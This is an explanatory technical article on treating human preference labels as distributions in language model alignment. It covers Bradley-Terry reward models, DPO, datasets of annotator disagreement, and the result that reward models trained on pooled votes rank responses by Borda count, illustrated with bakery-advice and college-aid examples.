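# Modelling human preferences as distributions in language model alignment

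## From human comparisons to a trained model

In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards the responses that people prefer. After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model can continue almost any passage in almost any style, good or bad. To narrow this down, developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train the model on the answers. The usual method keeps one winner per pair and fits one scoring function to everybody's choices. Modelling preferences as distributions instead means recording how people differ and using that record in training.

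Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job and open a bakery. Response A gives a direct recommendation with two reasons. Response B lists questions the person should answer first. Ten annotators (people, or models standing in for people) judge which response is better. Seven choose A and three choose B.

Each of these choices is a comparison, made up of a prompt, two responses and a vote. Developers can summarise the ten votes in two ways. The majority label keeps only the winner, A. The soft label, written $p$, keeps the share of annotators who favour the first response, here 0.7. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta et al., 2024) defines it more generally as an estimate of the true probability that people prefer one response to the other. Developers can get that estimate by averaging votes or by having a model score the pair.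 Ten votes give only a rough estimate, because ten people drawn from a population split evenly between A and B would divide seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time.

It is also unusual to collect ten votes on one pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and each ranking supplied a comparison for every pair in it. To save money, most comparisons came from only one contractor each, although contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If only one annotator had judged the bakery question, the data would show a win for A (or, three times in ten, for B) but not that annotators disagreed.

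### From votes to scores

InstructGPT's training used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had used this method to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to language models.

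Preference training usually starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Given the bakery question, it has some probability of writing A word for word, some probability of writing B, and so on for every other possible text. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.

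Developers then build a reward model, typically from a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. This number, $r(x,y)$, is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and it should predict how much people prefer the response. Annotators supply only choices, never scores, so the method needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

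Here $A \succ B$ means that an annotator prefers A to B, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the difference between scores.

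Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Writing $y_w$ for the winner of a pair and $y_l$ for the loser, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the comparisons in the data. The loss is large wherever the reward model gave a low probability to the choice an annotator actually made.

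The effect on the bakery pair depends on which record the developers kept. If all ten votes enter the data separately, seven loss terms fall as the gap widens and three rise, so the total loss is lowest where $\sigma$ of the gap equals 0.7, which is a gap of $\log(7/3)$, or about 0.85. If only the majority label enters, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that the best-fitting gap is the log-odds of the vote share, which is infinite when the share is 1. A real reward model never reaches an infinite gap because it has to fit many pairs at once with limited training. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that an annotator answers at random, which caps any predicted preference at 95%.

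### From scores to a policy

In the last stage developers train the policy to score highly, with a penalty for straying from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the responses the policy writes. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring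 answers.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. To show that $\pi^*$ is optimal, we divide the objective by $-\beta$ and collect terms, which gives the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ minus $\log Z(x)$, a quantity to be minimised. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the minimum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the formula a Bayesian reading, in which the reference policy is the prior belief, the scores are the evidence, and the trained policy approximates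 the updated belief.

$Z(x)$ cancels when we compare two responses, so we can calculate their relative probabilities for the bakery example. Suppose the reward model has learned the gap of 0.85 exactly and the reference policy is equally likely to write A or B. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy writes A seven times for every three times it writes B, which happens to match the vote. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the ratio is about 5.4 to 1. With their default of 0.1, it is $(7/3)^{10}$, or roughly 4,800 to 1. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but a reward model can reproduce a split vote perfectly and still lead to a policy that almost never writes the response three people in ten preferred.

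Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible text, so RLHF approaches the optimum by trial and error, with a reinforcement learning algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around this by running the formula backwards. Solved for the score, it becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores, and in the difference the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model:

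$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ serves as a score. Training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with both measured against the reference policy. Each pair affects the policy strongly when the implied scores rank the loser above the winner, and less as the winner's score moves further ahead.

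With majority labels, the pull towards a wider gap weakens but never reaches zero, and a pair that annotators split seven to three counts exactly as much as a unanimous one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises a concern raised by the inventors of identity preference optimization, a rival method: when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, DPO overfits the data and the KL penalty loses its effect. This happens because the target gap is infinite, and changing $\beta$ cannot make it finite.

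### What "binary and deterministic" runs together

Furuta and colleagues criticize this pipeline on the grounds that many alignment algorithms assume human preferences are "binary and deterministic", while real preferences vary from person to person. The quoted phrase covers three assumptions, and a method can drop one and keep the others.

Treating a single bit per pair as enough is a record-keeping convention that the mathematics doesn't require. The loss that Christiano and colleagues used already accepted a distribution over the two options as its label, but they put all the weight on one option unless the annotator called a tie. Single votes can still preserve information about disagreement across similar prompts. If a thousand prompts much like the bakery question each get one vote, around seven hundred will favor one answer and three hundred the other, and a reward model that cannot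 tell the prompts apart will learn to predict a probability near 0.7. Majority labels would lose that information, because all thousand would favor the same answer.

Majority labels introduce a second assumption, that the better response is settled, so A is better and the three dissenters were wrong. Bradley-Terry doesn't assume this, because it is a probabilistic model in which any vote could go either way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) contrasts the ideal case, where each comparison follows the scores exactly, with Bradley-Terry, a common way to allow for people being noisy and inconsistent.

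Replacing the majority label with a soft one still leaves the assumption that one reward function serves everybody. Under Bradley-Terry, a seven-to-three vote for A over B means that A is a little better for everyone, and that each annotator in effect tossed the same weighted coin. But perhaps seven of the annotators reliably want a straight answer and three reliably want to think it through. The pooled votes on this one pair cannot distinguish these explanations, but asking the same ten people again next week would help, because who voted for which response would change in the first case but not in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is not shown to the reward model, such as who voted. They prove that scores fitted when hidden context is present rank responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats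 the alternatives.

Adding more responses can expose the problem, though not always. Suppose we add a response C, and seven annotators rank the responses A, B, C while the other three rank them C, B, A. Every pair now splits seven to three. Bradley-Terry cannot fit this because its odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 7 to 3 and B beats C at 7 to 3, then A must beat C at 49 to 9, or 84% of the time, but the actual figure is 70%. Wills and colleagues measure this kind of mismatch and show that a larger model does not remove it, because it comes from giving each response a single number.

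### Where the noise model came from

Treating disagreement as noise is much older than language models. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the idea in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He proposed that a person's perception of quality, for example in a specimen of handwriting, fluctuates from one look to the next, so the person sometimes ranks the worse specimen higher. This happens more often the closer two specimens are in quality, so the proportion of votes indicates how far apart they are. Thurstone derived the law for one observer who judges the same pair many times. He also extended it to a group whose members each judge the pair once, an extension RLHF depends on too. This required a further assumption, which he thought safe if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimen.

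Economists call these random-utility models. Each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and the person picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment. In Thurstone's model, the disturbances follow a bell curve. If they follow an extreme-value distribution instead, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* that the two models usually fit data almost equally well. Ernst Zermelo used the Bradley-Terry formula to rate chess players in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

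Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper includes an example, retold by Bradley (1982) in *Paired Comparisons*, of how pooling votes can hide disagreement between judges. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three different diets, five times for each pair of diets. The pooled votes showed almost no preference (a chi-square statistic of 1.07, where chance alone exceeds 6 about one time in twenty). But one judge had picked the first diet once in ten comparisons and the other had picked it seven times, and the test for disagreement between them gave a statistic above 8. With only thirty judgments, this is more an illustration than a finding. Bradley and Terry could run the test for disagreement only because they knew which judge had cast each vote.

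Economists later modelled the differences between people directly. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s and to the mixed logit model, in which the strength of people's preferences follows a probability distribution across the population. In 2000, McFadden and Kenneth Train showed that mixed logit models can approximate any random-utility model arbitrarily closely under mild conditions. Imai and colleagues point out that standard DPO uses the same preference strength for everyone.

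### Four meanings of "distribution"

Researchers who propose to model preferences as distributions mean one of four things by "distribution", and the bakery question provides an example of each.

| What the distribution is over | What it describes | In the bakery example |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on a pair | How annotators divide between two responses | 70% for A, 30% for B |
| Scores for one response | A range of values for a response in place of a single number | A scores high with some annotators and low with others |
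| Reward functions in a population | Several complete ways of scoring, each with a weight | One that favours straight answers (weight 0.7) and one that favours questions (weight 0.3) |
| Outputs of a policy | How often the trained model writes each response | A and B at 7 to 3, or at 4,800 to 1 |

Knowing one of these is not enough to work out the others. A vote share of 0.7 fits both the coin-tossers and the two camps. Score distributions carry more detail, but they don't always show who likes what. For example, half of a population might give A a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0, with the same split for B. If the same people like both responses, nobody prefers one to the other, but if the people who like A dislike B, the population is evenly divided. The score distributions are the same in both cases. A weighted set of reward functions does record who likes what, since each function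 scores both responses, but it doesn't determine how often the policy should write A.

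## How much people disagree, and whether disagreement is noise

The split of votes on a pair is the easiest of these distributions to measure, because it only requires several people to answer the same question. Few public datasets include several answers per question. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses four that do, and reports the average share of annotators who sided with the majority in each.

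| Dataset | Annotators | Votes per pair | Average majority share | Average if every vote were a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Two crowdworkers and two domain experts | 4 | 63% | 69% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 3.5 | 74% | 72–73% |
| Reddit TL;DR | People comparing summaries | 7.6 | 84% | about 65% |
| PersonalLLM | Reward models | 10 | 76% | 62% |

The coin-toss averages are well above 50% because a small group usually produces a majority by luck. Four tosses split 4–0 one time in eight, 3–1 half the time and 2–2 the rest of the time, which gives an average majority of 69%. (The Reddit figure assumes seven or eight votes on every pair.)

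MultiPref's 63% therefore looks oddly low. With four independent votes, the average majority share should be at least 69%, however evenly the population is divided. The most likely explanation is that the total includes annotators who called a tie. Halpern and colleagues list 0.25 as a possible majority share, and a majority could hardly have only a quarter of the votes unless ties were counted. If so, the 63% figure treats annotators who had no preference the same as those who preferred the other response. HelpSteer2's 74% is barely above its baseline, and ties may matter there too, because annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 and could give both the same rating. Agreement is clearest on Reddit TL;DR, where annotators had the narrower task of choosing the better summary of a post. The PersonalLLM figure doesn't measure human disagreement, because its ten "annotators" are reward models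 with different training objectives.

The amount of disagreement measured can depend greatly on how ties are treated. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators compared research ideas and could call a tie. Two annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time but picked opposite winners only 10% of the time.

### What a handful of votes can show

Suppose 70% of all potential annotators would choose response A to the bakery question, and four of them vote. There is a 41% chance of a 3–1 split for A, the closest possible result to 70%. There is a 24% chance that all four choose A, which looks like consensus, and a 26% chance of a tie. About 8% of the time, most of them choose B, so the majority label is the opposite of what most of the population prefers.

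The typical error in a vote share is $\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)/n}$, where $p^*$ is the true share and $n$ the number of votes. For a true share of 0.7, this is 23 percentage points with four votes, 14 with ten and 5 with a hundred. Some datasets outside preference training have 50 or more votes per item. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, used one with 100 judgments per item on whether one sentence follows from another, and one with 50 judgments per image on what the image shows.

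Sampling error also limits how well anyone can check a model's predictions. Halpern and colleagues prove that if a model predicts a share $\hat p$ and the developers compare it with an observed share $p$, the expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big] = (\hat p - p^*)^2 + \frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n}$$

The second part comes entirely from having few votes. In the bakery example with four votes, it is about 0.05, so even a perfect prediction appears wrong. This part is the same for every model, so developers can still compare models over thousands of pairs, but they can't trust the share for any single pair.

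Singh and colleagues argue that where annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is itself the correct training target, not a noisy estimate of it. Their argument is about the whole population's votes, so even if it is right, the share of four annotators who choose a label is still a very noisy estimate of the share of the population who would choose it.

### What annotators disagree about

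Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had been released only in aggregate. They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it saw more consensus than the annotators had shown.

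Zhang and colleagues then read contested pairs and noted what might have divided the annotators. Several causes could apply to one pair.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
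| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One way of refusing against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. The table supports this only in part, because it is based on small hand-labelled samples and the researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. If one response is long and the other short, annotators could disagree because they have firm preferences about length, or because they barely preferred either response and picked one.

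Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can identify contested pairs. A sensible reward model should give the two responses similar scores when people disagree about them. The researchers measured how often the score gap was smaller for a strongly contested pair than for an uncontested one, where guessing would get 50%. Bradley-Terry reward models got between 44% and 49%, whether they were trained on majority labels or on every vote. Training on every vote made the MultiPref model less confident, lowering its average predicted preference on agreed pairs from 79% to 67%, but no better at identifying contested pairs.

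Language models used as judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73% of the pairs where annotators agreed and 74% of the pairs where they disagreed. For ambiguous prompts, judges also scored responses that covered several readings higher (8.5 out of 10 on average) than responses that asked the user for clarification (6.9). Such a judge would probably mark down the bakery response that asks questions, although three people in ten prefer it.

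### Who disagrees with whom

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records who gave each rating, which makes it possible to check whether the same people keep ending up on the same side. Votes alone don't show this. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and included samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. They filled in a survey about themselves and then talked to language models on topics they chose, with some conversations set aside for personal values or controversial subjects. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

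Participants largely agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. Their ratings of value alignment itself varied widely around an average of 54. No single model suited everyone. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared with three others picked at random, compared with 25% if all four were equally popular.

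PRISM is less useful for measuring vote shares, because participants wrote their own prompts and few people judged the same pair. Differences in ratings may also reflect differences in topic. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked at groups of nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked. People's preferences still differed, though Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sliding scale adds some noise to each person's ratings.

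In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender, with about three people rating each response. Ratings differed at least slightly in 85% of cases. This figure isn't comparable with a split vote, because two people who rate a response 4 and 5 out of 5 count as disagreeing. The differences between groups are more informative. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

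Those gaps suggest that part of the disagreement is systematic, since random errors would not correlate with gender or ethnicity. But knowing someone's group doesn't predict their ratings well, because agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who modelled an average woman and an average man instead of one average person would still miss most of the variation.

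### Telling noise from difference

A seven-to-three vote on the bakery question could have several causes. Some annotators may have clicked without reading. The prompt doesn't mention savings or dependants, so annotators may have imagined different people asking. Some may have been nearly indifferent and would choose differently tomorrow. Or seven may reliably want a recommendation while three reliably want questions.

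Researchers can detect carelessness by planting items with an obvious answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and they gave the top rating in 46 of 48 judgments of planted identical pairs. They were also consistent when the same pair came back later in reverse order, but agreement between annotators about similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha. These were not preference judgments, but they show that careful and consistent people can disagree a lot.

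Researchers can test whether an ambiguous prompt caused a split by adding the missing detail, collecting new votes and seeing whether the split disappears. The annotators' instructions may be ambiguous too. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) points out that OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standards. Coyne suspects that such vague instructions partly explain the low agreement in many datasets, because annotators are answering different questions.

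Comparing how often annotators agree with themselves and with each other can show whether they all answer at random with the same probabilities or each have a fixed preference. With a 70/30 split, two different annotators agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$) in either case. An annotator asked the same question twice gives the same answer 58% of the time if answers are random, but every time if preferences are fixed.

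Few preference studies measure how consistently the same person chooses when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. We would expect that rate if each person chose their usual favourite 80% of the time. When their first preference was slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason not to treat every split vote as a disagreement about values.

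People may be inconsistent because they find both responses acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 locally relevant prompts. Three people saw three responses to each prompt and marked each response acceptable or not, instead of choosing a favourite. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to most of the three participants, so keeping a single winner would have discarded another that most of them accepted.

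Chua and colleagues interpret this as several valid cultural perspectives existing side by side, and some of the participants' written reasons fit that interpretation. The 79% alone doesn't show it, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting at random at that rate would still have given about 80% of prompts two or more majority-accepted responses. A safer conclusion is that forced choice always produces a winner, even when the annotator would have been happy with either response.

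Consistency across prompts is the best evidence of a lasting difference between people. Someone who prefers the short answer about the bakery, and also about tax and gardening, probably likes short answers in general. Checking this requires knowing who cast each vote, which many datasets don't record.

Training results provide weaker evidence. Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings, handling disagreement between raters in different ways. Toxicity fell by 0.242 on their measure when they kept every rating, by 0.158 when they used majority labels, and by 0.039 when they used only responses on which all raters agreed. They take this as a sign that disagreement carries useful information. However, averaging the ratings worked almost as well (0.229), and averaging is the standard way to cancel out random error. The unanimous set was also much smaller than the others, which could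 explain its poor result.

### When to settle a split and when to keep it

Even a lasting difference may not be worth preserving. Coyne argues that this depends on why the developers consulted annotators, and distinguishes three roles.

Under *extension*, annotators stand in for developers who don't have time to judge everything themselves. The InstructGPT team described its work this way and selected contractors partly for agreement with its own judgments. On this view, an annotator who chooses differently than the developers would have is mistaken, even if the choice is sincere and consistent, and a majority label is usually good enough.

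Under *evidence*, annotators know something that the developers don't. Whether a medication dose is correct has a right answer, and voting can help find it. Eleven annotators who are each right 70% of the time will have a correct majority 92% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but not if they all share a misconception. When the question is whether a community finds a phrase offensive, developers want to know how opinion divides, so Coyne says they should keep the percentage who find it offensive rather than the majority label.

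Under *authority*, annotators act as a small legislature. They have a right to decide questions such as whether a model should take sides in a political controversy because they represent the public. Developers who rely on this role need a random or representative group, and removing people for disagreeing undermines the role. Developers don't necessarily have to preserve the split, since legislatures routinely settle disagreements by majority vote. Coyne leaves the choice of rule to further moral argument.

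Only one of these cases, evidence about a community's views, clearly requires a vote share. Coyne's scheme also gives developers a lot of freedom over length and formatting, the largest causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found, because style has no correct answer and the product is theirs. A critic could reply that tastes in length are harmless, easy to accommodate and important to users. Coyne partly allows for this by noting that annotators may know customers' preferences better than developers do.

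One vote on overall quality often mixes these roles. An annotator may reject a response because it contains an error, is too long, or refuses a request it should have granted. Coyne recommends asking about such qualities separately and choosing annotators, instructions and voting rules to suit each one. For the bakery question, developers could ask whether the advice is financially sound and settle that by majority, then ask whether people want a recommendation or questions and keep the full distribution of answers. This costs more, but a single overall vote does not record which of the two questions divided the annotators.

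## What a single reward model does with disagreement

Fitting one reward model to many people's votes combines their preferences by some rule, even if nobody chose one. People have different reward functions, but the data record only how votes divide on each pair of responses, and the fitted model gives each response a single score. Under the assumptions of the theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the rule is Borda count, an 18th-century voting method.

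### The Borda count theorem

The theorem concerns one prompt with a fixed, finite set of responses. It assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that each response can have any score, regardless of the others' scores. Votes depend on hidden context, such as who is voting, so for each pair of responses $a$ and $b$, training can recover at most the overall share of votes for $a$ over $b$, $P(a \succ b)$.

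The proof is short. For one pair, the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score gap is the predicted share minus the actual share, $\sigma(r(a)-r(b)) - P(a \succ b)$. Changing the score of $a$ changes the gap in every pair that includes $a$, so at the minimum these differences must add up to zero:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of $a$ multiplied by its number of opponents. The fitted model therefore gets each response's average win rate right, even though it can be wrong about every pair. Adding $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ to both sides includes $a$ itself in the sum on the left, which becomes $f(r(a))$, where $f(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r(c))$. Since $f$ is increasing and is the same for every response, a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

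We can check this on the earlier example, in which seven annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C and three annotators rank them in the order C, B, A. Every pair splits 70 to 30, which no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce. The Borda counts are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The best-fitting scores put adjacent responses about 0.58 apart, so the model predicts that A beats B 64% of the time and beats C 76% of the time. The correct figure is 70% in both cases, and the two predictions average 70%, which matches A's Borda count.

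If one response wins every vote, its best-fitting score is infinite. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to prevent this, and the ranking result still holds. The theorem also covers DPO. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that the factor by which DPO raises or lowers each response's probability follows the same Borda order.

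*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation above to Zermelo's 1929 paper and the closest earlier version of the theorem to a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues. Siththaranjan and colleagues connected the result to hidden context, which makes it apply to any population whose members disagree.

### When the assumptions fail

Training on majority labels leads to a different rule from training on all the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. Response $a$ is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, $b$ is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and $c$ is worth 2 to everyone. People vote for whichever response they value more, so $a$ wins 60% of the votes against each of the others, and $b$ wins 90% against $c$. Response $a$ has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for $b$ and 2 for $c$) and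 wins both of its head-to-head votes. But $b$ has a higher Borda count (0.65, against 0.60 for $a$), so a reward model trained on all the votes ranks $b$ first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of Borda count, which can rank another response above one that wins all its head-to-head votes.

With majority labels, the 90% win over $c$ counts the same as a 60% win, and $a$ comes first. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues identify the result as the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win. Discarding the vote shares happens to help here, because the majority favours the response with the highest average utility in every pair.

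The theorem can also fail if annotators compare some pairs more often than others, as *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) stresses in restating it. Bradley-Terry scores, unlike Borda counts, adjust for the strength of a response's opponents, so a response that has mostly faced weak opponents needs a higher win rate to earn the same score.

The least realistic assumption is that every response can have its own score. A real reward model uses one set of parameters to score everything, so changing one score changes others. If scores could be set independently, a response A that everyone prefers to B would have to rank higher, because anyone who prefers B to some third response C also prefers A to C. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that this guarantee can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons,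 and the rest of the data can outweigh the unanimous pair. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study this limitation in models that first convert a response into a list of features and then score the features. In their example, two thirds of voters prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. All three responses have the same Borda count, so the best-fitting scores are equal and the model predicts a tie on every pair. If the features don't distinguish two responses, the model must give both the same score, however people voted.

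Dong and colleagues split the reward model's excess loss into two parts, one from different responses that share the same features and one from disagreement that no single score can fit. Richer features reduce the first part but expose more of the second. In their experiments, the total was often lowest with a medium number of features. In principle, though, extra features cannot worsen the best possible fit, because the scoring function could ignore them, so the result probably reflects limits on data or training.

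### When the ranking matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. Suppose we write a person's utility for a response as the population average plus a deviation. If the deviations are independent from one response to the next and have the same distribution for every response, the reward model ranks responses by average utility. (A technical condition ensures that even a small advantage affects some votes.)

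To see why, suppose $a$ has a higher average utility than $b$. Their deviations have the same distribution, so $a$ beats any third response at least as often as $b$ does. $a$ also wins more than half of the votes against $b$. Its Borda count is therefore higher.

Momentary errors of judgment, as in Thurstone's model, could plausibly meet these conditions, but lasting differences in taste usually don't. An annotator who likes response A to the bakery question because it is direct will probably like other direct answers too, so the deviations are not independent. The deviations also have different distributions if one response is controversial and another is bland, because people's utilities for the controversial one vary more.

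The ranking can still be right when the conditions aren't met. For example, if one person values every response five points less than other people do, independence fails, but the five-point difference doesn't change their votes. Even when the ranking is right, the theorem doesn't cover the size of the gaps between scores, which determine how strongly the policy favours one response over another.

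### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developers ask customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Richer students benefit slightly, while poorer students miss information they need to work out how to pay for college.

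Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, because it wastes a little of their time, and 20% gain 10 units. Including it raises average utility by $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$. But if everyone votes for what they prefer, 80% vote against including it. With only two responses, Borda count is the vote share, so the reward model scores the response without the information higher by $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If the reference policy is equally likely to include or omit the information and the KL coefficient is 0.1, the optimal policy omits it about a million times for every time it includes it.

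The vote would be the same if poorer students gained 1,000 units instead of 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use anonymous comparisons to rank options correctly by average utility, so the problem is partly in the data.

Random error in voting helps a little. Suppose each student's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with these utilities as scores. Students who lose 1 unit vote against the information only 73% of the time, while those who gain 10 almost always vote for it. The information loses by about 58 to 42. Shirali and colleagues give a similar example in which 90% of people slightly favour a response that the other 10% find offensive. That response has the lower average utility but still wins about 56% of the votes.

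The chatbot's customers may be richer than the students its developers want to help. The developers could correct for this by recruiting more low-income annotators or giving their votes more weight, but even a perfectly representative vote would not record how much each person stands to gain or lose. Telling the reward model each student's income would help with both problems, because it could then learn that the information is valuable to some students and not to others.

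### Why strong feelings count for less

Siththaranjan and colleagues also derive a formula that compares Borda count with average utility directly. Let $u(a,z)$ be the utility of response $a$ to a person with hidden context $z$, and let $F_z$ be the cumulative distribution of that person's utilities across all the responses. $F_z$ converts a utility into a percentile, the share of responses that the person values less, with ties counting as half. If people always vote for the response they value more, then

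$$\mathrm{Borda}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big], \qquad \text{average utility}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[u(a,z)\big]$$

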